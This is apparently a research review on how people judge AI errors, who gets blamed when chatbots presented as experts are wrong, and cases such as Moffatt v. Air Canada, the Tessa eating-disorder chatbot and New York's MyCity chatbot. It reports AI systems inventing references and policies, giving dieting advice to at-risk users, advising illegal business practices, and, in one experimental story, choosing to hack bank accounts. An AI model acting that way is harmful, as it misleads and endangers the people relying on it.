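How well the result applies to chatbots is also uncertain. In a screening exercise, people can find out fairly quickly whether the advice was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract may find out months later or never, so they may not notice the repeated errors that reduced reliance on the automated expert.

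### How many errors people would accept

Another way to measure tolerance is to ask people what error rate they would accept. In 2023 Lenskjold and colleagues described how a team at a Copenhagen hospital did this after a program for assessing osteoarthritis of the knee misclassified its first patient. The team surveyed employees of the radiology department, who on average would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans but only 6.8% from AI.

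If the department applied those limits strictly, it would keep a human reader who was wrong about 11 patients in 100 but reject a program that was wrong about 8. Lenskjold and colleagues suspected that a general mistrust of AI contributed to the difference. They also thought that a program might lack the goodwill that coworkers build up with each other, and so be forgiven less.

There are better reasons for a stricter limit on programs, though. A flaw in a program can affect patients at every hospital that installs it, while a radiologist's bad habit affects only that radiologist's patients. Staff also know roughly what kinds of mistake a colleague makes but may not know this about a new program, so a 7% error rate from the program can be more worrying than an 11% rate from the colleague.

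These views came from one department's employees rather than patients, and they concerned a low-risk diagnosis. People may also tolerate more or fewer errors in practice than they say in a survey, since Khadpe's participants judged their own patience poorly. The acceptable error rate presumably also depends on the use. Freel and colleagues cite research suggesting that 80–90% accuracy, which people accept in everyday situations, may seem too low in critical ones.

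### Serious errors and late errors

People give some mistakes more weight than others, which an error rate doesn't reflect. Freel and colleagues had 364 people take the role of either military operators looking for security threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person worked with an AI system that labeled 14 images. In most groups the system made one mistake, always a false alarm, and in the others it made none. The mistake was either minor or serious, and it came first, last or at a random point.

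Trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 in the groups assigned to minor errors and 3.03 in those assigned to serious ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, and averaged 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military setting, people who saw a minor error at the end trusted the system about as much as people who saw no error.

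The system was right about 13 of the 14 images in every group that saw an error, so a company could not have predicted these differences from the system's accuracy. A serious mistake at the start did less harm, probably because 13 correct answers followed it. But each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and none of the differences was reliable in the social media setting. With the error-free groups left out, the effects of seriousness and timing barely remained, and the extra harm from a serious error at the end was no longer statistically clear.

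All participants were judging an AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been easier on a person. Some made the comparison themselves, including one who refused to trust the system because its mistake could have killed people in a situation this participant thought a human would have handled correctly. This participant objected partly because the error didn't look like one a human would make. People may react the same way to an invented reference, since a tired scholar might get a date wrong but would be unlikely to make up a whole paper by accident.

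### When an AI corrects a human expert

Two recent experiments reversed the usual roles by making the human wrong and the AI right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), Kim, Daneshi and colleagues had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser missed an invalid course choice. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or got an automatic alert from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

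Students whose adviser had made a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though the mistake had not harmed them. Trust in the AI was not measurably higher among students who had watched it catch an error than among those who had watched it confirm a correct plan. Trust in the adviser tended to fall less when an AI was involved, but this could have been due to chance.

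Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a medical setting. A further 166 people imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made two errors or none, and the scan always succeeded in the end. In the combined data from both experiments, errors lowered all eight measures of how people saw the human expert, including honesty and goodwill as well as skill. The researchers found no reliable effect on trust in the AI, and no sign that people judged the technician's errors more severely than the course adviser's.

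The AI did affect opinions of the technician. People rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician had to ask for its help and 4.61 when there was no AI. Ratings of the course advisers showed no such pattern. Patients may see automatic monitoring as a sign of a well-run clinic and give the technician some of the credit, though the experiment can't confirm that.

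These experiments can't show whether people hold errors against humans more than against machines, which would be the opposite of algorithm aversion, because the AI was never wrong. It also did its job equally well whether it caught a mistake or confirmed that there was none, which may be why trust in it barely changed. The experiments do show that correcting an error doesn't fully restore trust in the expert who made it. They also suggest that an AI gains little trust from correcting an expert, so a company can't count on visible corrections to build goodwill before its system makes a mistake.

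### Does a humanlike manner help?

Brendel and colleagues found that people excuse minor errors more readily in a humanlike agent. They recommend humanlike design most strongly for chatbots that are more likely to make errors, such as those based on language models, and see less need for it in chatbots that follow reliable scripts.

In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analyzed nearly 35,000 chats between a mobile phone company's chatbot and its customers. They found that the chatbot's humanlike appearance reduced satisfaction among angry customers. An experiment with 201 people gave the same result. In another, with 419 angry participants, those whose problem remained unsolved thought worse of the company if its chatbot had seemed human. When the chatbot solved the problem, its appearance made no difference.

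A further experiment traced the effect to expectations. People thought a humanlike chatbot would perform better, and they were less inclined to buy from the company when it didn't. The researchers then told customers not to expect too much before the chat began, and angry customers no longer gave the humanlike version lower ratings. As an example of such a warning, they quote Slack's chatbot: "I try to be helpful (But I'm still just a bot. Sorry!)".

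The two findings are compatible because people excuse small slips in a humanlike chatbot but not a failure to help, as with the unresponsive shop agent at Penn State.

A confident false answer doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it may look like a small slip, especially to a user who only half notices it, but have serious consequences. Under Brendel's mechanism, customers stay satisfied partly because they make less effort to find out what caused the error. That is harmless if the cause was trivial, but if the chatbot regularly invents refund rules, users who looked for the cause would have learned not to rely on it.

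### What apologies repair

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied which apologies people want from chatbots. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made one of three mistakes. It suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who wanted to be an engineer, gave a confusing time for a restaurant booking, or cited a paper on mindfulness that didn't exist. The user pointed out the problem, and the chatbot apologized and corrected it. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. The apologies were of three kinds, a bare "I'm sorry", one that added an explanation, and one that expressed sympathy for the trouble caused.

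When the chatbot apologized for a mistake, participants overall preferred an apology that explained the mistake, and they liked a bare apology least. After biased career advice, they preferred a sympathetic apology, since some of them took an explanation about biased training data as an excuse. After an invented paper, they had no clear preference. They were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented paper than after a wrong booking time, though the two mistakes made them about equally angry.

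The chatbot explained the invented paper by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification", and then offered another reference. Pozzi and Mazzarella's witness regained his credibility because his explanation showed that he had had good reason to be confident. The chatbot's explanation showed that it had no good reason to cite the first paper and hadn't checked the second one either. An honest explanation of a hallucination can therefore be a reason to trust the system less, which may be why the explanation had no clear advantage here.

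The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether it restored their trust, and the repair that followed always succeeded. Research that Ashktorab and colleagues review comes closer to measuring trust. Robots that apologize seem more likable, but those that also say how they will fix the problem seem more capable. Acknowledging and explaining a failure improves trust more than compensation alone, although compensation leaves people more satisfied at the time. Kim and Song found that a humanlike agent regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machinelike agent regained more by blaming something external.

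An apology also can't reach people who never noticed the error. In all three of Ashktorab's conversations, the chatbot apologized only after the user had noticed the mistake and complained.

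## Who is blamed when a system presented as an expert is wrong

*Beyond bullshit* argues that a chatbot that apologizes for an invented reference can't be accepting responsibility for it, even if it seems to, because an apology has to come from a moral agent with capacities that chatbots lack. If anyone is responsible for the mistake, it must be the company that offers the system, the developer that built it or the person who relied on it. How the company described the system may affect which of them people blame.

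### What an invitation to trust commits a company to

Some philosophers think that a person who tells you the time gives you a quite different reason for belief than a clock does. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran defends this idea, known as an assurance view of testimony. He argues that a person who tells you something openly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this assurance is itself a reason to believe it. It also gives the listener what Moran calls "a right of complaint" if the claim is false (quoted in Townsend 2020, *Trust and commitment in collective testimony*).

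Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, separates telling someone something from merely asserting it in their presence. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't believe her, he slights her, but he could ignore the remark without slighting anyone if he had only overheard her telling somebody else. Hinchman explains this difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust. The speaker intends the listener to be entitled to believe her simply because he recognizes what she is doing, without separate evidence that she is reliable. In exchange, she takes on part of the responsibility for his belief, and he may hold her to account if she can't give a reason for what she told him.

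Groups can also give their word, for example through an authorized spokesperson, as Townsend discusses. A company that puts a chatbot on its website and calls it a medical expert appears to be doing something similar, since people usually take an expert's word because they can't check it. But the chatbot can't stand behind what it says, because it has no money to pay compensation and no standing of its own to lose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that readers want people who assert something publicly to stake some reputation on it. The company does have money and a reputation, and it invited people to rely on the chatbot. On an assurance view, then, the company should answer for what the chatbot tells people, and if it refuses, it has asked them to rely on an assurance that nobody gave.

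Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that responsibility passes to the company so easily. A person who makes a statement is responsible to a particular listener for its truth. Löhr argues that users can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot unless they treat the chatbot itself as responsible to them in this way, and that treating it as a stand-in for its owner doesn't remove the difficulty. Either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility that includes them. Löhr prefers the second option. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) also finds the stand-in theory unsatisfactory.

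People worry about gaps in responsibility partly because companies can neither control nor predict what a learning system will do. A company can't control or predict each sentence its system produces, but it can predict that some will be wrong. OpenAI listed errors first among ChatGPT's limitations on the day it launched. A company that knows its system will sometimes be wrong and still calls it an expert can hardly claim that the errors were unforeseeable.

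A harder objection is that users don't take a chatbot's word but rely on it as an instrument. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot output is literally meaningless and that users treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. They can still learn about the world from it, much as they do from scientific instruments. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because no speaker in the exchange assumes responsibility. Hinchman's example allows for this distinction between trusting a speaker and relying on an instrument. If the man had seen the woman bang her watch against a lamppost, he could doubt the time she gave him without slighting her.

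But people who sell instruments make promises too. Suppose a company sells a test and says it gives the right result 98 times out of 100. If that figure is correct, the company has broken no promise to the two people who get wrong results. Now suppose the company offers the same system as an expert, without a figure, and it answers 100 customers one at a time. The company has invited each customer to believe their own answer, so the two who get wrong ones each have a complaint. Under the instrument objection, the company is therefore still responsible, but for a rate of accuracy rather than the truth of every answer. The objection helps only a company that has stated a rate.

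Human experts are not at fault for every wrong answer either, but they can often show that they had good grounds for the answer. A company would find it harder to show this for its chatbot.

### The path model of blame

Psychologists can use the path model of blame, developed by Malle and colleagues, to predict whom people blame, as opposed to who ought to answer for the harm. According to the model, people first ask whether someone caused the harm and then whether that person did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, people consider the person's reasons. If it was not, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

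In an invented example, a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy website's chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for back pain. It says yes. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. In one version of the example, the pharmacy calls the chatbot "your digital medical expert", and in the other it calls it "your shopping assistant".

| | "Medical expert" | "Shopping assistant" |
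|---|---|---|
| Did the pharmacy help cause the harm? | Yes, it supplied the answer | Yes, it supplied the answer |
| Did it have an obligation to prevent it? | Yes, it offered professional advice | Yes, though people may think it weaker |
| Could it have prevented it? | Yes, by testing or blocking such questions | Yes, in the same ways |
| Did the customer help cause the harm? | Yes, she took the pill | Yes, she took the pill |
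| Did she have an obligation to prevent it? | Hardly, since few people double-check a pharmacist | More so, since an assistant is no authority on drugs |
| Could she have prevented it? | Yes, by reading the leaflet | Yes, by reading the leaflet |

The expert label mainly changes obligations, since nobody intended the harm and the label doesn't change what anyone could have done. If this model of blame is right, the label should move blame from the customer to the pharmacy. It is less clear how much blame the chatbot itself would get. People who think of it as an expert may feel that it should have known better than to give the answer it did, and some of the blame would then go to a party that can't pay compensation.

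Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on people who acted as jurors in cases of unintended harm involving generative AI. They answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligation and capacity, then divided the fault among the parties. When one party had more of these factors than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if each juror's shares were shuffled at random among the parties. The model implies that two parties with the same factors should get roughly equal shares, but their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% after shuffling.

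The model therefore predicts fairly well who gets more blame, but predicts poorly how much they get. In the pharmacy case, it predicts that the company should get at least as much blame as the customer when the system is labeled an expert. When the system is labeled an assistant, both the company and the customer have an obligation and a capacity, so the model predicts equal blame, but this prediction deserves little confidence.

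### When people blame the machine

How much people blame an AI system depends heavily on how much it decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about a user, an AI system and some hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI at 78.4 for blame and the user at 45. They also thought the AI had been better able to foresee the harm.

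A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided.

| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user ordered the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Once the AI had chosen the method, letting it choose the goal too made almost no difference. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. People judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been in the same role. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, people saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of a cause than before, but the AI's share did not fall.

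An "expert" presumably exercises judgment, while an "assistant" follows instructions. Calling a system an expert might therefore lead people to blame it more, if the label makes them see it as more autonomous. However, Carro and Lagnado changed what the AI did, not its label. Their bank-robbing AI also differs greatly from a system that gets a drug interaction wrong, and they mention earlier healthcare research that found fairly similar blame for humans and AI. Their most useful result here is perhaps the one on developers, which suggests that people see users as less responsible when reminded that somebody built the system.

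### When people blame the human

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* appears to show the reverse. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 people were given a story about a two-member team at a bank that handled loans and had a problem, such as discrimination against applicants. The story did not reveal which member had caused the problem. One member was always human, and the other was an AI for some participants and a second human for the rest.

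People held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even though nothing in the story suggested that the human had done anything wrong. The gap was smallest in the first experiment, in which participants imagined being the employee (47.8 against 40.8), and largest when they judged somebody else in a case of serious harm (65.6 against 51.4).

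The researchers traced the effect to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as limited by its instructions and role, and the human as able to question or overrule it. Whether they thought the AI had a mind did not explain the result. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the effect went in the same direction in all four experiments, which is reasonably strong evidence.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had chosen a crime, while it was unclear who had made the bank's mistake. The comparisons also differed, since Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with the human who used it, whereas the bank experiments compared a human who worked with an AI with one who worked with another person. A human can get more blame for working with an AI even when the AI also gets a lot of blame.

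When a user acts on a chatbot's wrong answer, the chatbot produced the answer but the user decided to rely on it. People who focus on the answer may blame the chatbot, while those who focus on the decision may blame the user.

### A tool that shares the blame

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people hold a system responsible even when they regard it as a mere tool. The researchers gave 746 people a story about a driver whose car had an AI-powered warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants then said how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

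After a crash, participants rated the AI 47 points more responsible if it had been active, and the driver 28 points less responsible. They still held the driver more responsible than the AI, by 68 points. When the car avoided the crash, being active raised the AI's rating by 137 points, and participants gave it about as much credit as they gave the driver. It made no difference whether the system spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. In every version, participants agreed that the AI was a tool.

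Longin and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 194 people, using only the version with a crash and no AI label on the warning system. This time, participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of how a system is described, and it suggests that the word "AI" alone can make people hold a device partly responsible.

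The comparison is limited because the two groups took part in separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to read about an AI or an ordinary device. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points in the follow-up when the device was active. This drop was not statistically reliable in Longin and colleagues' model, but it is not far from the 28-point drop in the main study. The evidence that the AI label leads people to blame the machine is therefore better than the evidence that it leads them to blame the driver less.

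### When jurors can't blame the machine

An AI system can't be a defendant, so a court has to assign its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign that share. Each of their 199 American participants judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked to divide the fault again.

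In the first round, 69 of the 190 people who had passed the checks on both cases (36%) gave the AI some fault in one of them. Jurors faulted the AI in about 40% of verdicts on the leaked manuscript but in under 10% of those on the weight-loss plan, the case closest to bad medical advice. One juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting a company's data saw no reason to blame its maker separately. Another gave it 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

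Three jurors happened to give identical first verdicts on the manuscript case and then went different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Second juror, second verdict | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Third juror, second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

The first juror passed the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the proportions between the three remaining parties by dividing each of their shares by 0.85. The third cut the company's share and gave more to the victim and the user.

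Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user, and they measured it in two ways. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, the second and third jurors both leaked blame, as did 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If the other parties should absorb it in proportion to their original shares, only the third juror did, along with 27% of those verdicts. The 27% figure is better evidence that people actively push blame towards users and victims, because the 73% includes jurors who only scaled up their original verdict. By either measure, slightly more verdicts leaked blame to the user alone than to the victim alone.

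Small changes in how jurors assign fault can have large financial effects. Under the rule that most favors defendants, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, so one percentage point could cost a victim with a $100,000 injury the full $100,000. Under the more common approach, which reduces compensation in proportion to fault, it would cost $1,000. Telling jurors about the rule seldom led them to move a party's share of fault across such a threshold.

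Under American law, a company that calls its system an "AI employee" could increase its own liability, even if it expects protection from making the system sound like a separate worker. Employers normally have to answer for an employee's entire share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court added the two together. The European Union instead treats AI systems as products, and from 9 December 2026 it applies strict liability to newly released ones, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless.

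### The missing comparison of labels

None of these experiments compared a system presented as an "expert" with one presented as an "assistant". Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's autonomy, the bank experiments varied whether the teammate was an AI, and Nguyen and colleagues varied who could be at fault and which legal rule applied. Only Longin's team varied a description, by removing the word "AI".

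Wiles and colleagues' "AI employee" experiment and Hou and colleagues' test of human-sounding language come closer to addressing this question because both teams changed the wording and asked about responsibility, but neither team's wording presented the AI as an expert.

The claim that authoritative framing shifts blame therefore remains a prediction, but it would not be difficult to test. Researchers could show people the pharmacy's wrong answer under each label and have them divide the fault among the pharmacy, the developer, the customer and the chatbot, then repeat the exercise without the chatbot on the list. The path model predicts that the customer's share will be smaller under the expert label in the first round. The second round would show whether her share stays smaller, or whether the expert label had moved fault from her to the chatbot, in which case some of it might return to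 her.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for accidents involving automated systems in which the nearest human operator takes an excessive share of the responsibility, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

The first death in a collision with a self-driving car may be an example. A car from Uber's program killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and philosophers have debated since then whether anyone could properly be held responsible for it. Löhr recounts that the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The conviction alone doesn't prove that the driver took too much of the blame, because the driver may have been careless, and Elish's idea applies only where the operator had less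 control than the blame implies.

The way a company describes its system after a failure can help shift blame onto its employees. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict (Killoran and Park, 2026, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*). The families alleged that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew it had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If that is accurate, the reviewers are the right people to question. If they mostly followed the algorithm, calling it only a guide moves the blame onto employees who had little real say.

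Companies may not always prefer grand descriptions of their AI systems. An impressive description helps sell a system, but a modest one is more useful to the company's lawyers, so a company can describe the same system differently in its advertising and in court.

Killoran and Park argue that investigators should pay attention when people blame the machine. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible and that blaming it can shield executives and engineers, but they argue that the complaints also contain information. People who say they don't know how a system works point to a lack of transparency. Those who say it overruled them point to an institution that gave it too much control, and those who call it unethical point to a broken moral standard. By the same reasoning, a patient who protests that "the expert" was wrong would be giving evidence about how the company presented the system.

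When a customer uses a chatbot alone, there is no human operator to blame for its errors. The customer is the nearest human, and so may be blamed for an error as well as harmed by it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to blame a customer for relying on its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but did not get the money. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

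An Air Canada representative admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline nevertheless argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity was Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had not explained, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own words.

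To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another, or why they should trust the policy page more than the chatbot. Rivers ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 for the fares and the rest for interest and fees.

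The chatbot's authority came from Air Canada's website, and its title played no part in the decision. The airline had not presented it as an expert and told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system it was. The decision still follows the testimony argument quite closely. The airline had offered customers information about its own fares, and the tribunal member, Rivers, held it responsible for the answer even though a machine had written it.

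A label could matter more in a case where the customer's trust was in dispute. Reasonable reliance is part of the legal test, and relying on a "medical expert" for advice about a drug is presumably easier to defend than relying on a "shopping assistant". That would agree with the path model, since in both the company would bear more responsibility for an error because of the authority it claimed.

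### Google's summaries

A Munich court has applied similar reasoning to a much larger system, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the decision of 28 May 2026. The court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable after a summary falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams.

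German case law protects search engines that only list what other people have published. According to the broadcaster DW, the judges decided that this protection did not cover Google's AI-generated search results, because the AI makes new statements when it summarizes and evaluates the results in its own words. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments, and *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* adds that the sources Google cited did not support the false claims. Google plans to appeal. Whether a printed warning should make users responsible for checking is a separate question from what they supposedly already know.

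Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling. They argue that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and that if using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful writers with error-prone software. They accept that liability might make some AI lawyers and doctors too expensive to run. They cite tests in which about 10% of Google's overviews contained mistakes, and calculate that this amounts to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but the true number would still be very large.

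The Munich case supports holding companies responsible, but on different grounds from the assurance view. Moran's right of complaint belongs to the person who was told something, but the publishing house was the subject of a false answer that Google gave to other people. It had not asked Google for information or accepted an invitation to trust. The same is true of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing in Ontario because an AI summary wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

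## Which AI products were withdrawn, and what had been promised for them

An organization can shut down its AI system within hours of a mistake, while a court can take years to decide who is liable. If presenting a product as an authority makes people less tolerant of its errors, organizations are likely to withdraw such products sooner, and over smaller mistakes, than products they presented modestly.

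The table compares five withdrawals, with times counted from the first public criticism.

| Product | How it was presented, and by whom | Who showed the error | Time to withdrawal | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa (2023) | "A meaningful prevention resource", by an eating disorder charity | A consultant who had had an eating disorder | One day | It may have given harmful information | Offline "until further notice" |
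| MyCity chatbot (2026) | A source of "trusted information", by New York City | Two newsrooms | About 22 months | Cost, then the end of a "beta test" | A link to the city's website |
| Apple's news summaries (2025) | A way to save time, by Apple | The BBC and other journalists | About five weeks | Apple was working on improvements | Back after six months with a red warning |
| Gemma in AI Studio (2025) | A tool for developers, by Google | A US senator | Hours | "To prevent confusion" | Still open to developers by other routes |
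| Search summaries on liver tests (2026) | "Helpful" and "reliable", by Google | *The Guardian* | Under two weeks | None for individual removals | Reworded searches still produced summaries |

### Three complaints about Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the charity received several complaints about Tessa's advice but withdrew the chatbot only after the last one.

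In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. The wording soon disappeared, and Tessa stayed online. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, says it dealt with another unsuitable answer in early 2023, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, did not know which incident Cass meant.

By May 2023, Thompson had told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline after more than 20 years and "begin to pivot" to automated help from Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, heard about the plan and tried the chatbot. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell described the exchange on social media, and NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.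 The plan to replace the helpline staff had become public less than a week earlier (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

The charity and the chatbot's name were the same throughout, so the new role may explain why NEDA reacted differently. But the advice was also worse the third time, since a calorie target is more dangerous to someone with an eating disorder than a tip about snacks. Maxwell also complained in public, when many people were already angry about the helpline. Thompson later said NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

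Tessa's reputation also rested partly on research into an earlier version. A team co-led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had built and tested a chatbot that could only give prewritten replies. Cass then added a feature that generated new answers, so the experts' backing no longer applied to the system people were using. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA says nobody told it.

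NEDA said publicly that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program", and the charity also blamed "bad actors", according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. Maxwell had asked the chatbot only how it supported people with eating disorders, and then for details.

### New York's chatbot survives for 22 months

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office said the chatbot would give them "actionable and trusted information" on subjects such as regulations and how to avoid fines. The same announcement called the chatbot a pilot and the site a beta, meaning an unfinished version released for testing.

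On 29 March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's MyCity chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Earlier that month, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had said that what happened in the Air Canada chatbot case "can't happen to government", because government couldn't risk losing people's trust "even one time".

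New York City kept its malfunctioning chatbot online. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (The Markup, 2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe". Staff rewrote its page to describe it more prominently as a beta product and to warn against using it for legal or professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A year later the city expanded it to cover government services generally.

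When city auditors examined the chatbot in 2025, the technology office told them it was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) recalculated accuracy for August using the number of questions people had asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The auditors also found that people had asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but only 70 had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", and 50 of those chose "thumbs down".

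Those 50 clicks are about 2% of the questions but 71% of the ratings. The city's method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, including anyone who left with a wrong answer and didn't know it, as most visitors to the invented Housing Law Adviser did. The auditors' percentage could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people may be more likely to click. Neither figure shows how many errors New Yorkers would have accepted if they had noticed them all.

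Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, removed the chatbot. In January 2026, while looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars, roughly 0.004% of the gap. City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, called the removal "an easy move". A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reports and suggested the cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The errors contributed to the withdrawal, but only after the people who had praised the chatbot had left office.

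By 4 February, the chatbot's page carried a notice that its "beta test has ended". Only months earlier, the technology office had told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. Calling a product a test can lower expectations at the start, and lets the owner close it later without admitting that it failed.

### Apple's summaries under other people's names

Apple's software for summarizing phone notifications was meant to save people time by combining several alerts into one short one, as described in The Independent's *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts over inaccuracy issues*. Apple did not present it as an expert. In December 2024, the software turned a BBC alert into the false news that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) noted that it also changed a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant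 for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

The BBC complained about Apple's AI-written summaries. Apple replied in January 2025 by promising to make clearer that AI had written them, which drew more criticism. On 16 January it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

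The false headlines appeared next to the publishers' logos, as if they came from the publishers' own apps. This gave the summaries an authority that Apple had not claimed or earned. An analysis in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* emphasized the damage to news organizations, which depend on being trusted. These organizations could also make their complaints heard.

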